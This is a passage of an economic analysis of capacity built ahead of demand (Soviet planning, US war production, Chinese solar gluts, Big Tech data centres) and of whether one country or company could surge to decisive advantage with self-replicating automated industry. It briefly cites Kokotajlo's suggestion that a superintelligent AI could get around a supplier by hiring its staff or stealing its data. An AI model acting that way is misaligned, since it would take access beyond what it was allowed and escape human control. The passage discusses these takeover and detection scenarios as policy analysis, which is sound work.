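The 2013 paper "Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?" compares Stalin's economy with a projection of pre-war trends under the tsars. It calculates that his policies left people worse off by the equivalent of 24 per cent of their consumption between 1928 and 1940, and better off by about 16 per cent after 1941. Allen thinks the pre-war trends could not have continued, because Russian growth before 1914 had relied on high wheat prices that later collapsed. He thinks Russia would have looked more like Latin America or India without the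 revolution.

Allen has the better argument about wheat, but neither side can test its claims about an economy that never existed. Both accept that a state could expand industry far beyond consumer demand and keep it growing at about 5 per cent a year for a decade.

#### Why growth slowed

The German invasion of 1941 interrupted this growth, which resumed after the war. Growth was slowing by 1970, and output per head had stopped rising by 1985. Allen gives several causes, including poor planning, but a shortage of labour is especially relevant to automation. By the 1950s nearly everyone in the countryside who could be spared had found other work. The state kept adding machines without enough new workers to run them, like a workshop adding a twentieth lathe for ten workers. The economist Martin Weitzman estimated in 1970 that Soviet industry was unusually bad at substituting machines for people.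 The economy had plenty of investment and no need to worry about customers, so its slowdown supports Binder's claim that scarce labour can stop growth by itself.

### American war production, 1940 to 1944

In May 1940, as German armies overran France, President Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft that year.

| Year | Military aircraft | Merchant ships (million gross tons) |
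|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,000 | 0.5 |
| 1941 | 19,400 | 1.0 |
| 1942 | 47,800 | 5.5 |
| 1943 | 85,900 | 11.4 |
| 1944 | 96,300 | 9.3 |
| 1945 | 49,800 | 5.8 |

Aircraft production grew 16-fold in four years, doubling once a year on average. Shipbuilding grew about 22-fold in three years, then declined as the yards switched to more complicated ships. Production by human workers therefore grew as fast as Binder expects automated industry to grow, but only for a few products, whose makers could draw steel, labour and machine tools from the rest of the economy. The whole economy grew by about three-quarters from 1940 to 1944, or 15 per cent a year.

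Much of that growth came from people and machines that had been idle. About one American worker in seven was unemployed in 1940, counting those on government work schemes. Coolidge Review's *The Great Depression’s Hidden Economic Miracle* describes war spending as closing the gap between what the economy produced and what it could have produced. Carmakers also stopped making civilian cars in February 1942 and used their plants for tanks, trucks and aircraft engines. By 1944 few workers were idle, and growth had already slowed.

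The government was the customer and the main investor. Military spending rose from about 2 per cent of national output in 1940 to about 40 per cent in 1944. The government also paid for roughly two-thirds of new manufacturing plant, because few private firms would have built a bomber factory that might be useless in three years. Private investment fell below 4 per cent of output. Taxes covered a little under half of federal spending during the war, and borrowing covered most of the rest.

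Unlike Feldman's planners, the Americans put most of the output into weapons. They reinvested in new plants for a short time, until they had enough to supply the war, then largely stopped and used what they had built for several years.

#### Did factories learn to produce more?

Engineers and economists have long held that war plants became more efficient as they gained experience. Most of the evidence was that plants that had made more were more productive, but this could also be because the military gave more orders to plants that were already productive. Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by Necessity*, dealt with this problem by using changes in military strategy. When the armed forces needed more of one type of aircraft, the plants that made it received more orders for reasons unrelated to how well they were run.

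Ilzetzki found that the extra orders raised productivity, mainly in plants with little spare capacity. Those plants improved their methods, sent more work to outside firms and reduced absenteeism. In an early version of the study (Ilzetzki, 2021), he estimated that 1 per cent more demand raised productivity by 0.2 per cent. Plants with spare capacity met the extra demand mostly with equipment they already had.

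*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) found the opposite trend across the whole sector. Total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labour and capital together, fell by 3.7 per cent a year from 1941 to 1944, or about a tenth in all. From 1941 to 1948 it fell by 1.4 per cent a year. Comparing 1941 with 1948 avoids the difficulty of valuing wartime goods, because production was mostly civilian in both years.

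In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, Field attributes the decline mainly to sudden, radical and temporary changes in what factories made. Most of what workers learned was how to build a particular bomber or ship, which the country soon stopped building.

The two findings are compatible because a production line can improve every month even if the sector as a whole is becoming less efficient. Ilzetzki counts the aircraft that came off an established production line, while Field's figures also include factories that were retooling, waiting for materials or making something for the first time.

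Field's result suggests that calculations of how fast today's economy could switch to building machines may be too optimistic. In Binder's fast-growing economy, machinery rises from about 1 per cent of output to 17 per cent. That is also a sudden change in product mix, and American manufacturers became less productive when they made one. General-purpose robots might retool faster than people did, and software could carry lessons from one plant to all the others. Ilzetzki's result also suggests that owners who build far ahead of orders may improve more slowly, because spare capacity removes the pressure to find better methods.

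#### The return to peacetime

The government cancelled most of its remaining contracts within weeks of Japan's surrender, so factories made only about 1,400 military aircraft in 1946, down more than 98 per cent from 1944. Total industrial production fell by more than a quarter between 1944 and 1946 but was still about a third higher than in 1940. Households had saved a lot during the war, and they now bought the cars and houses they had gone without.

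The government sold some war plants for civilian use, often at a steep discount. It spent about \$200 million on the Geneva steelworks in Utah, then sold the plant to U.S. Steel in 1946 for \$47.5 million. A private investor who had expected that price would not have built the plant.

### Solar panels, batteries and cars in China

Chinese solar manufacturers expanded in peacetime, and many hoped to make a profit. They made about 125 gigawatts of panels in 2020 and almost 590 in 2024, according to the country's solar industry association. Output doubled about every 1.8 years, without robots that could replace most workers.

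#### Why firms kept building

Solar companies, battery makers and carmakers earned high profits in the early 2020s, and each wanted a larger share. In *Does China’s Anti-involution Campaign Finally Have Teeth?*, a podcast from the Chinese policy consultancy Trivium China, the analyst Cosimo Ries says that close observers of these industries could see trouble coming in 2020, because the announced plans made no sense when added together. But a company that didn't build would have lost its customers to a rival with a larger, more modern factory. Ries calls this a prisoner's dilemma, and says that companies still can't stop cutting prices, because a rival would undercut any that did.

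Local governments made the expansion easier to finance. Ries says their industrial policies aided much of it, while Beijing signalled which industries it favoured. A city may gain from a factory even if the factory makes no profit. China collects much of its value-added tax where goods are made, so a factory brings the city revenue even if its products go abroad. It also brings jobs, and officials can cite it as growth when they seek promotion.

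China has invested about 40 per cent of its output for more than a decade, compared with about a quarter worldwide. In Binder's transition figures, an automated economy that invested 40 per cent would double its energy output in about three years. China's GDP grew by 4.5 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate it would take almost 16 years to double.

#### What happened to prices and profits

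Solar panel makers sold many more panels, but only at much lower prices. Between 2022 and 2024, yearly output roughly doubled while the price fell from a little under 2 yuan per watt to about 0.7 yuan, so the value of a year's output fell by about a quarter. As in the appliance example with an elasticity below 1, firms as a group earned less as output grew, but each still had a reason to expand.

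Solar manufacturers have lost money for about 14 quarters in a row, according to Trivium China. Carmakers' profit margins fell from nearly 8 per cent in 2017 to about 1.5 per cent in the first half of 2026. Sorensen's *China Says It Has Too Much Competition* cites an estimate that China is on track to make five to eight times as many solar panels as it is projected to need domestically. Exports take some of the surplus, but worldwide demand hasn't kept up either.

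Chinese industry as a whole showed much less strain. It used 73.1 per cent of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, down 1.5 percentage points from a year earlier, according to the official release reprinted in 每经网's *2026年三季度全国规模以上工业产能利用率为73.1%* (2026). Electronics makers used 80.2 per cent and carmakers 66.2 per cent. Caixin's *三季度工业产能利用率微升至73.1% 汽车制造业创10个季度以来最低* (2026) reports that the overall rate was the second lowest since the spring of 2020, although solar and battery firms had begun to recover.

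The surplus in a single product can be much larger than the average. Makers of polysilicon, the purified silicon in solar cells, had capacity for about 3.2 million tonnes a year in January 2026, according to pv magazine's *China’s competition regulator halts $7 billion plan to consolidate polysilicon industry* (2026). In October, SMM expected output to fall below 90,000 tonnes in November as producers made agreed cuts (*Weekend Polysilicon Industry Meeting Held Again!*). At that rate, they would use about a third of their capacity.

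Shareholders bore much of the cost through these losses. Suppliers also helped finance the price war, since carmakers took about 170 days on average to pay them. Foreign buyers got cheap panels and cars, and foreign competitors lost sales.

#### Beijing's campaign against "involution"

Chinese officials use the word "involution" for competition so intense that nobody gains from it. The Politburo took up the problem in July 2024, and for much of the next two years the leadership relied on meetings, warnings and promises of self-discipline.

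Six polysilicon makers planned to raise about \$7 billion to buy and shut about a third of the country's production capacity. The competition regulator stopped them in January 2026 because a joint agreement to limit output and raise prices looked like a monopoly. Polysilicon futures fell 9 per cent on 8 January and another 8 per cent the next day, pv magazine reports.

Polysilicon producers had found it easier to raise their prices than panel makers did. PV Tech's *Chinese polysilicon leaders warned off coordination over monopoly concerns* (2026) gives industry figures showing that polysilicon prices rose 38.9 per cent in the first 11 months of 2025, while panel prices rose only 2.3 per cent. The firms that turn polysilicon into panels had to absorb the difference.

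Officials then targeted sales below cost. In August eight producers with more than 90 per cent of China's effective polysilicon capacity promised to end such sales and to report anyone who made them, according to Global Times' *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales* (2026). In September the government issued rules for calculating cost, because existing law banned dumping but did not explain in detail how to measure it, according to Xinhua's *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products* (2026). In October leading producers discussed output cuts and a price of at least 43 yuan per kilogram. According to SMM, no ministry took part, and traders doubted the price would hold.

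Xinhua quotes an official who says the campaign is showing results. Trivium China's *Beijing's Involution Toolkit* says "It hasn't worked", but finds the newer measures more promising. Carmakers have promised to pay suppliers within 60 days, and in April 2027 the government will reduce the tax rebate on exported electric vehicles from 13 to 9 per cent. Both changes make it harder to finance a price war, but neither closes a factory. Ries thinks Beijing keeps putting off capacity cuts.

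Investment has nevertheless begun to fall. Manufacturers invested 2.9 per cent less in January–October 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and total fixed investment fell 8.1 per cent, according to WAM's *Chinese economy maintains stable growth in October* (2026). Retail sales grew by only 1.0 per cent.

In *Anti-Involution, Overcapacity and China's Domestic Demand Problem*, Li argues from weak sales like these that China's deeper problem is too little domestic demand, not too much capacity. That is plausible for cars and appliances, which Chinese households would buy more of if they had a larger share of national income. It is less plausible for solar panels, because higher household spending would hardly increase demand for them fivefold.

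A surplus can also shrink because demand catches up, as with batteries. Chinese output of lithium-ion batteries rose by 39.5 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s value-added industrial output rises 5.3% in first three quarters* (2026). A battery maker that built too much in 2023 may have made a sound investment early, provided it could survive until demand grew.

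### AI data centres, 2025 to 2026

Four American companies are now expanding at a similar speed with far more money. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta spent more than \$210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Much of this paid for data centres and their chips. Three of the four have raised their spending plans for the year since January, and Microsoft's plan is also above Fitzgerald's January estimate.

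| Company | Planned spending for 2026, as of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | \$200 billion | \$220 billion |
| Alphabet | \$175–185 billion | \$195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | Over \$140 billion (estimate) | \$170 billion |
| Meta | \$115–135 billion | \$135–145 billion |
| Total | Over \$640 billion | \$720–740 billion |

The total is equal to a little over 2 per cent of American GDP, far less than the United States put into the war or the Soviet Union into its factories. For the companies, however, it is close to everything they earn. In the first nine months of 2026, their operations brought in \$498 billion and they invested \$496.7 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish report. That is a reinvestment share of almost 100 per cent, up from 64 per cent a year earlier. Alphabet and Meta have stopped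 buying back their own shares. (Fitzgerald's nine-month total is higher, at over \$515 billion, probably because he counts some leased equipment.)

#### Fear of falling behind

Executives have been open about one of their motives, the fear of investing too little or too slowly. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that investing too little was a much greater risk than investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in being too slow. A state that fears its rival's factories reasons the same way, but its concern is security rather than market share.

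Such statements also help to justify spending that investors dislike, so they aren't conclusive evidence of motive. A more ordinary reason for the companies to build is that customers are buying. Revenue at Google's cloud business, which rents out computing power, rose 103 per cent from a year earlier to \$30.7 billion in the third quarter, and its operating profit tripled to \$11.1 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Revenue from Microsoft's Azure cloud service grew by 48 per cent. Microsoft cut its spending plan by \$5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, not because it lacked customers.

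The data centres are therefore in use, unlike much of China's polysilicon capacity. The companies are building before they earn the profits needed to recover their investment, but they may not be building more than current orders require.

But some of those orders come from other firms building ahead of profit. Google's cloud revenue includes sales of its AI chip systems, which other companies use to add computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic, AI developers in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google have invested, are also large cloud customers. If investors stopped funding AI developers, some of the demand for data centres would disappear at the same time as the money to build them. Tugan-Baranovsky's economy, in which machines are sold to people who make machines, has the same weakness.

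American companies that build AI computing capacity ahead of demand also create immediate orders for Chinese suppliers, such as circuit-board makers. Profits at Chinese electronics firms doubled in the first nine months of 2026, partly because of demand for AI computing, and that increase accounted for 9.6 percentage points of the 15.5 per cent rise in all industrial profits, according to Global Times' *China's industrial profits rise 15.5% in first nine months of 2026* (2026).

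#### How much longer they can pay

The companies have little spare cash flow left. Alphabet's cash flow after capital spending was negative \$9.1 billion in the third quarter, its second negative quarter in a row. It issued \$28.7 billion of debt and raised \$12.4 billion by selling shares. Its share price fell about 11 per cent after it reported these results.

Lenders are financing part of the cost. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued \$218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The same report cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could spend \$1,163 billion in 2027, about \$163 billion more than their operations would bring in.

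Companies that were earning large profits before the boom could borrow that much for a year or two. They could not go on increasing their spending by 60 or 80 per cent a year unless revenue from AI grew at a similar rate. Servers also wear out or become obsolete within about six years, so the companies would have to keep spending heavily just to maintain what they have. The expansion is still under way, and it is too early to say whether weak demand will end it.

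### What kept the building going, and what stopped it

In each of these cases, someone other than the final consumer was willing to pay for the capacity. Fear of a rival, whether an army or another solar company, was usually part of the reason, but it was not enough by itself. Chinese solar firms could not have kept expanding without support from lenders and local governments, and the American government had to pay for plants that private firms wouldn't risk building.

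The Soviet expansion ended because the economy ran short of workers, the American one because the government won its war, and the Chinese one because manufacturers ran out of buyers at prices that covered their costs. None ended because consumers had all they wanted. A state that could hold down consumption kept building for decades. Solar companies expanded quickly for about four years, and many kept their plants after the profits had gone. Building ahead of demand may therefore leave an owner with an enormous industry, even if the owner later regrets building it.

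These cases all concern actors who built, so they can't show how often actors choose not to build. Firms that considered entering the solar market in 2021 but stayed out, for example, don't appear in counts of idle factories.

A larger limit of these comparisons is that the Soviet Union, wartime America and China all relied on human labor, drawing on people who had been idle or poorly used, such as peasants, the unemployed and rural migrants. Full automation would remove the shortage of workers that slowed the Soviet economy, so a determined state could perhaps keep growing much faster and for much longer. But automation would not have created demand for American bombers in 1946 or made solar panels profitable in 2024.

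A Chinese city that supports a loss-making factory partly for its jobs would have less reason to support an automated one that employs nobody. But a glut might last longer, because factories that need little labour can keep running when prices are low.

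## Could one actor surge by surprise?

If most owners wait for orders and one keeps building, the builder will have more industry than the others. It could be the first to expand, expand without the others noticing, or get so far ahead that they can never catch up. Any of these can happen without the other two. UBTECH and Tesla were among the first to build large humanoid robot plants, and both announced it publicly. A state might hide a robot plant for years and still have too little industry to worry anyone. A country might also build openly and get too far ahead to catch because its rivals thought its factories were a bad investment.

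### How long a small seed takes to catch up

Suppose a seed equal to 1 per cent of a rival's industry doubles every year while the rival stands still. It matches the rival after $\log_2 100$ doublings, or about 6.6 years. If the rival grows by 3 per cent a year, this takes 6.9 years. The doubling time matters much more than the rival's growth. If the seed doubles every two years, it needs 13 years to match even a static rival.

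The seed looks unimportant for most of this time. After three years it is only 8 per cent of the rival's size, and in the last year it grows from half the rival's size to match it.

The rival may not stand still for that long. If it starts expanding $t$ years after the first actor, and both then double every $T$ years, the ratio between them settles at

$$R = R_0 \, 2^{t/T} ,$$

where $R_0$ is the first actor's initial size relative to the rival.

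| Initial size relative to the rival | After a head start of 1 doubling | 2 doublings | 4 doublings | 7 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 2 per cent | 4 per cent | 16 per cent | 128 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 50 per cent | Equal | 4 times | 32 times |
| Equal | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times | 128 times |

Binder writes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. That holds if the two actors start at the same size. An actor a quarter of its rival's size would need the same head start just to catch up, and one that started at 1 per cent of its rival's size would reach only 4 per cent. A short head start therefore mostly helps actors that are already large.

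### Starting from today's economy

The formula assumes that both sides can double at full speed from the day they start. Today's economies can't, because they make too few machines. Binder estimates the resulting delay in two ways.

In the simpler estimate, investors put a share $f$ of the existing economy's output $Y$ into an automated sector each year, and that sector also reinvests everything it makes. If it grows at the rate $\lambda$ on its own, its capital $K$ changes at the yearly rate

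$$\dot K = \lambda K + fY .$$

Starting from nothing, it produces as much as the whole existing economy after

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln\left(1 + \frac{\lambda v}{f}\right)$$

years, where $v$ is the capital needed per unit of yearly output. Because $f$ is inside the logarithm, spending much less causes only a modest delay. If investors put in 13 per cent of output, about what the United States now invests in physical capital, Binder finds that total output doubles in about five years. At 0.1 per cent it takes about twelve.

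One-thousandth of American output is about \$30 billion a year, a seventh of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together invested in the third quarter of 2026. Many firms and states could afford that. But the estimate overstates how fast a small starter could grow, because it assumes that an automated sector of any size can grow at full speed. A small system would have to buy its chips and bearings, so it could grow only as fast as its suppliers allowed. Those suppliers would also know how much it was buying.

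Binder's transition figures come from a more detailed estimate, which divides the American economy into 71 industries and calculates the quickest way to reach the fastest-growing mix of industries. The table shows how many years energy output takes to reach each level if new equipment starts working immediately.

| Assumptions | Twice today's output | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current plant use | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
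| Robots and computing at estimated cost | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| The same costs, plants running day and night | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Machinery and metals double within months, because the economy makes so little of them now. Energy takes longest because it is already a large industry, so there is little slack to redirect, and because power stations need a lot of capital. Dismantling buildings and equipment that a fast-growing economy doesn't need would save a few months at most, since much of the surplus is housing, and people are using most of the rest.

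In the bottom row, an economy that already had the right mix of industries would grow at 0.71 a year and reach eight times its starting size in 2.9 years instead of 4.9. A country that has kept making consumer goods would therefore reach that size about two years later than one that has already changed its mix, even if both are the same size and start on the same day.

The slow start can also lead the other side to underestimate a head start. Suppose two equal countries follow the bottom row two years apart. When the second one starts, the first has not yet doubled its energy output. When the first reaches eight times its original output, the second is at about two and a half times, a ratio of about three, which eventually settles at about four. A government that judged the danger by the gap when it responded would underestimate the eventual gap by more than half.

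### What others would see

An expansion large enough to matter would need power stations, mines, machine tools and imported parts. The United States generates roughly 4,400 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and a seed that used 1 per cent as much would need the output of five or six large nuclear reactors. Rivals could see the reactors or solar farms from space, though they might not know what the electricity was for.

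A large country could hide such a seed more easily than a small one. China's electricity output has recently grown by roughly 500 terawatt-hours a year, so another 44 would barely show in national figures. But if the seed doubled every year, it would add about 350 in its fourth year, making national electricity use grow about 70 per cent faster than usual. The seed would by then use 16 per cent as much power as the United States.

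Orders for machinery could give an earlier warning. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machines and construction workers when an automation boom starts, which would raise the prices of physical goods. Some of the best machine tools come from Germany and Japan, whose manufacturers would notice a customer that doubled its orders every year. A state could avoid being noticed by making its own tools, but few countries make the full range.

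GDP would be a poor way to detect a surge. The economist Phil Trammell said in an interview with Epoch AI that "real GDP is not a quantity". Statisticians weight the growth of each good by how much people spend on it. If a country doubles its output of machines each year while their price halves, spending on them stays the same, and a hundredfold increase in machines can look like steady growth in one modest industry. Measures of electricity, steel and machine tools in physical units don't have this problem.

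The factories are also easier to notice than to understand. Anyone could count China's solar plants in 2022, yet foreign competitors still lost much of their market. An observer who believes that firms build only what they can sell will expect the owner of a new robot plant without customers to go bankrupt. Being surprised by a misjudgment like this seems more likely than being surprised by a secret industry, because nobody has to hide the factories.

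How much a mistake would matter depends on how fast the factories double. Suppose rivals recognise an expansion when it reaches 5 per cent of the size of their own industry, then take some years to decide, build and reach the same growth rate. The table shows how large the expander's industry would end up relative to theirs.

| Doubling time | Rivals take 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
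| 2 years | 7 per cent | 14 per cent | 28 per cent |
| 1 year | 10 per cent | 40 per cent | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 20 per cent | 3.2 times | 51 times |

At Binder's basic growth rates, a small actor could surprise its rivals only if they hesitated for several years. If output doubled every four to eight months, which he thinks is possible after engineers redesign production around robots, three years of hesitation would be enough for them to lose the lead. An actor that started as large as its rivals would need much less time because it would not have to catch up first.

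### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

While growth is steady, a late starter stays behind but doesn't fall further behind. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that growth after human-level AI may not be steady. More output would pay for more AI systems and robots, which would improve technology as well as produce goods, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger. He illustrates this with the equation

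$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0 t} ,$$

in which an economy of size $Y$ grows at the rate $kY$. Suppose one country produces 100 and initially grows at 10 per cent a year, while another produces 50 and grows at 5 per cent. After five years they produce 200 and 67. After nine years they produce 1,000 and 91, and the larger country's lead has risen from 2 to 11 times. The equation gives it infinite output in year ten, so it can describe only the approach to some physical limit.

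Davidson calls the argument speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much. Binder's growth rates give the argument little support because he holds technology fixed, which gives a constant doubling time. One country could leave the rest behind in the way Davidson describes only if technology kept improving quickly as its industry grew.

#### Trade

If countries trade freely, the larger trading bloc grows faster, whatever the size of its members. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to grow alone, the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. In Forethought's version of this argument, a country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

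Davidson thinks one actor could surge ahead. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. America and its allies already produce more than half of world output. But Britain's rise took generations. The argument about trade blocs also treats the rest of the world as one coordinated economy, so a leading country with 40 per cent of output might still outgrow the others if they didn't cooperate.

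The members of a bloc also have to trust each other. If countries with 51 per cent of output can leave the other 49 per cent behind, then members with 26 of those 51 percentage points can later do the same to the members with the remaining 25. Davidson considers this a real objection, though he doubts it would stop allies with a common ideology or a single country, whose government could prevent a breakaway.

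#### Self-sufficiency

No country makes everything it needs. Davidson gives the example of ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. If trade stopped, the United States would have to replicate ASML's work. He imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would keep that share, and if its output then doubled every year, it would return to its previous level in about 19 months.

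The example depends on the break shrinking every economy by the same proportion. If a country with 60 per cent of output fell to a third of its former output while the others fell only to half, the two sides would produce the same amount. The leader would do better to replace its imports gradually, which Davidson considers more plausible than a sudden break, but this would take longer and give the other countries more warning.

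### Whether rivals could copy fast enough

A third objection is that rivals can copy the leader's technology, and Davidson finds it more convincing than the objections about trade and self-sufficiency. Copying a technology is usually easier than inventing it, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for decades. A rival can take a robot apart or learn from an AI system that the leader sells access to.

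The leader's own companies would also spread its technology. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make more money by directing German workers in German factories than by waiting for factories at home. The new robots would then be in Germany and would build the next ones there. In Forethought's account, stopping this would take a large and well-coordinated government effort that would make the leader poorer in the short run. Davidson thinks an alliance against authoritarian states, or a small group that had seized power, might make that effort.

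AI use today mildly supports the view that technology would spread. CADE's *New US report links artificial intelligence to renewed economic divergence* describes a US government finding that America and China lead in advanced AI, while middle-income countries account for a large share of its use. Using a chatbot is much easier than building a robot industry, so factories might spread more slowly.

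Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Davidson that copying happens at human speed. If AI made one country's research a hundred times faster, he argued, German engineers would still need months or years to understand its latest machine, which would be obsolete by then. Spying would also get harder, because few people would know the secrets once AI systems did the research. Davidson answered that the Germans would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying at least as much as invention.

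The disagreement depends on how good the followers' AI would be. Kokotajlo assumed that other countries would be at least six months behind in AI, at a time when six months made an enormous difference. Davidson accepted that a country could outgrow the rest if it acquired more than half of the world's useful physical capital in that time, but he doubted that factories could double in number every few months so soon. If doubling took a year, as in Binder's basic calculation, the followers would have better AI long before the leader had most of that capital.

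In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo argued that a project with a technological lead of between four months and three years might keep it and be able to dominate the world. He later withdrew a key step of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because he had confused the number of ideas a leader keeps to itself with the time others need to catch up. If a leader has 30 secret ideas and everyone else finds 10 a year, the lead is three years. If shared progress then speeds everyone up to 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas give a lead of less than four months.

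He compares the leader and follower to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind pushes both cars, as public research helps both leader and follower, the gap in seconds shrinks.

Other countries benefit less from a leader's factories than from its ideas, because a published design helps everyone while a machine works only for whoever has it. If each country builds its machines mainly with its own machines, a two-year head start stays at two years, and the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's grows as long as growth keeps accelerating. Machine exports weaken this effect, as does foreign investment if the host country can keep or tax what the factories make. Kokotajlo pointed out that European colonial powers built factories and railways abroad without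 giving up control of them.

Forethought also considers how a country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest could keep its lead after others had caught up in technology. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of the world's output could claim much more than 60 per cent of these resources, which it would have to do to increase its lead rather than just keep it.

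### Could a single company do it?

A company would be easier to coordinate than a country but would start with much less. In Forethought's example, one company has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and buys \$1 trillion of physical capital. The rest of the world has about \$400 trillion. If the company has nine months before a competitor catches up, its capital has to double every month:

$$\$1 \text{ trillion} \times 2^9 = \$512 \text{ trillion} .$$

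Doubling once a year, the company would need 8.6 years, even if no one else grew. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest less than \$1 trillion in 2026, and much of that is for data centres, which can't manufacture anything.

Davidson thinks this probably won't happen but calls it "strikingly plausible". He later raised his estimate because he thinks the nine months should start after a burst in which AI systems improve their own software. By then they might be able to design machines that copy themselves much faster. Existing companies could still demand a share of the profits. ASML, for instance, could refuse a poor offer and wait for the runner-up in AI to make a better one. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI would get around ASML by hiring its staff, buying from its suppliers or stealing its data.

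Ordinary industrial growth can't produce this result. The company would need hundreds of trillions of dollars' worth of machines in nine months, while Binder finds that energy output can't double within two years. The company would therefore need a new kind of machinery, such as self-copying devices far smaller than today's machines, and governments would have to allow a private firm to build it.

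### When a lead grows and when it fades

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated a leading and a following bloc 4,000 times. The leader has a head start of three months to two years in AI technology, the use of AI across the economy, and computing hardware. Its lead can then shrink as the follower copies the leader, or grow as income from AI pays for more hardware and better AI.

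The length of the head start had little effect on whether a lead lasted. When investment adjusted quickly, the gap tended to close in about 20 per cent of runs after a three-month head start and 22 per cent after a two-year one. But the leader became a hundred times richer within 20 years in 62 per cent of runs with the longer head start, compared with 46 per cent with the shorter one.

These shares depend on the values that Sytsma chose to test, so they are not probabilities. One number in the model determines whether a lead in AI technology shrinks or reinforces itself, and the lead reinforces itself across five-eighths of the range tested for that number. It is therefore unsurprising that 96 per cent of the hundredfold leads involved self-improving technology.

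In the simulations, only 80 of the 2,024 hundredfold leads arose mainly because the leader reinvested its income in hardware, the model's closest equivalent to a self-replicating factory. Leads that grew without self-improving AI also took longer, a median of about 14.5 years compared with 10, according to Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*. But the model limits each bloc's spending on this hardware to about a tenth of its output, while Binder considers economies that reinvest half or more. The simulations therefore probably understate how fast factories alone could widen a lead.

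Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. A package of moderate measures, such as restricting the leader's chips and supplies, prevented a hundredfold gap in two-thirds of the runs without self-improving AI, but in only 6 per cent of those with it. Acting earlier generally worked better. In these runs, the follower slows the leader down instead of building its own factories. The model also leaves out alliances and military power, according to the shorter article. A follower might find it much harder to cut off a leader that makes nearly all its own parts.

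### What restraint does to the chance of a surge

Weak demand makes a surge harder by slowing the development of robots and the industries that supply them. A state that suddenly decided to expand would first have to build much of the supply chain, giving others years to notice. This protection is limited because firms that buy robots only to save on wages could still develop industry to the point where it can copy itself.

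An actor also gains more by expanding alone when its rivals hold back. If it doubles every year for four years, it grows 16-fold relative to rivals that stand still, but only fourfold relative to rivals that double every two years. Rivals that have held back also lack the machine-making industry they would need to respond, and by Binder's figures this puts them about two years behind. And if everyone expects factories without customers to close, they may mistake the start of a surge for another glut.

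A glut could determine who is able to surge. When prices fall below cost, unsupported firms leave the industry, while those with patient owners or state lenders stay. If that happened with robots, as it did with solar panels, most of the remaining capacity could be in one country. China already installs most of the world's new industrial robots. Other countries would have sensibly bought cheap robots from abroad, but lost the firms that could have helped them respond to a surge.

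The chance that someone tries to surge ahead also depends on how many actors could expand. If each independently has a 5 per cent chance of trying, the chance that at least one tries is 23 per cent with five actors and 64 per cent with 20. Weak demand gives profit-seeking firms less reason to try, but has much less effect on a government that wants weapons or an owner who wants factories for their own sake.

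The table combines these effects, using percentages invented for illustration. Multiplying the first three rows gives the chance that one actor gains a lead the others can't close.

| | Strong demand, many build | Weak demand, robots stay poor | Weak demand, many countries have good robots | Weak demand, one country has them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast self-replication becomes possible | 60 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
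| One actor then expands well before the others | 30 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| The others respond too late | 20 | 40 | 25 | 60 |
| All three happen | 3.6 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.0 |

In the second column, weak demand makes a surge less likely because it keeps robots from becoming good enough for fast self-replication. Rivals are twice as likely to respond too late when demand is weak as when it is strong, so weak demand lowers the overall chance of a surge only if it cuts the chance of fast self-replication by more than half. A cut that large is plausible while robots still need years of expensive development that customers are paying for.

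The balance changes once wage-saving robots can do most factory work. In the third column, many countries have these robots, so more of them could expand, but the others can respond with robots of their own. One actor may well expand first without getting permanently ahead. In the fourth column, the others no longer have the robots or suppliers they would need to follow. Restraint adds most to the danger in that case, especially if factories can double in months.

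Rivals can reduce that danger without filling the country with factories they don't need. If they recognise an expansion when it reaches a fraction $d$ of their own industry, and want to keep it below a fraction $m$, they have to match its growth rate within

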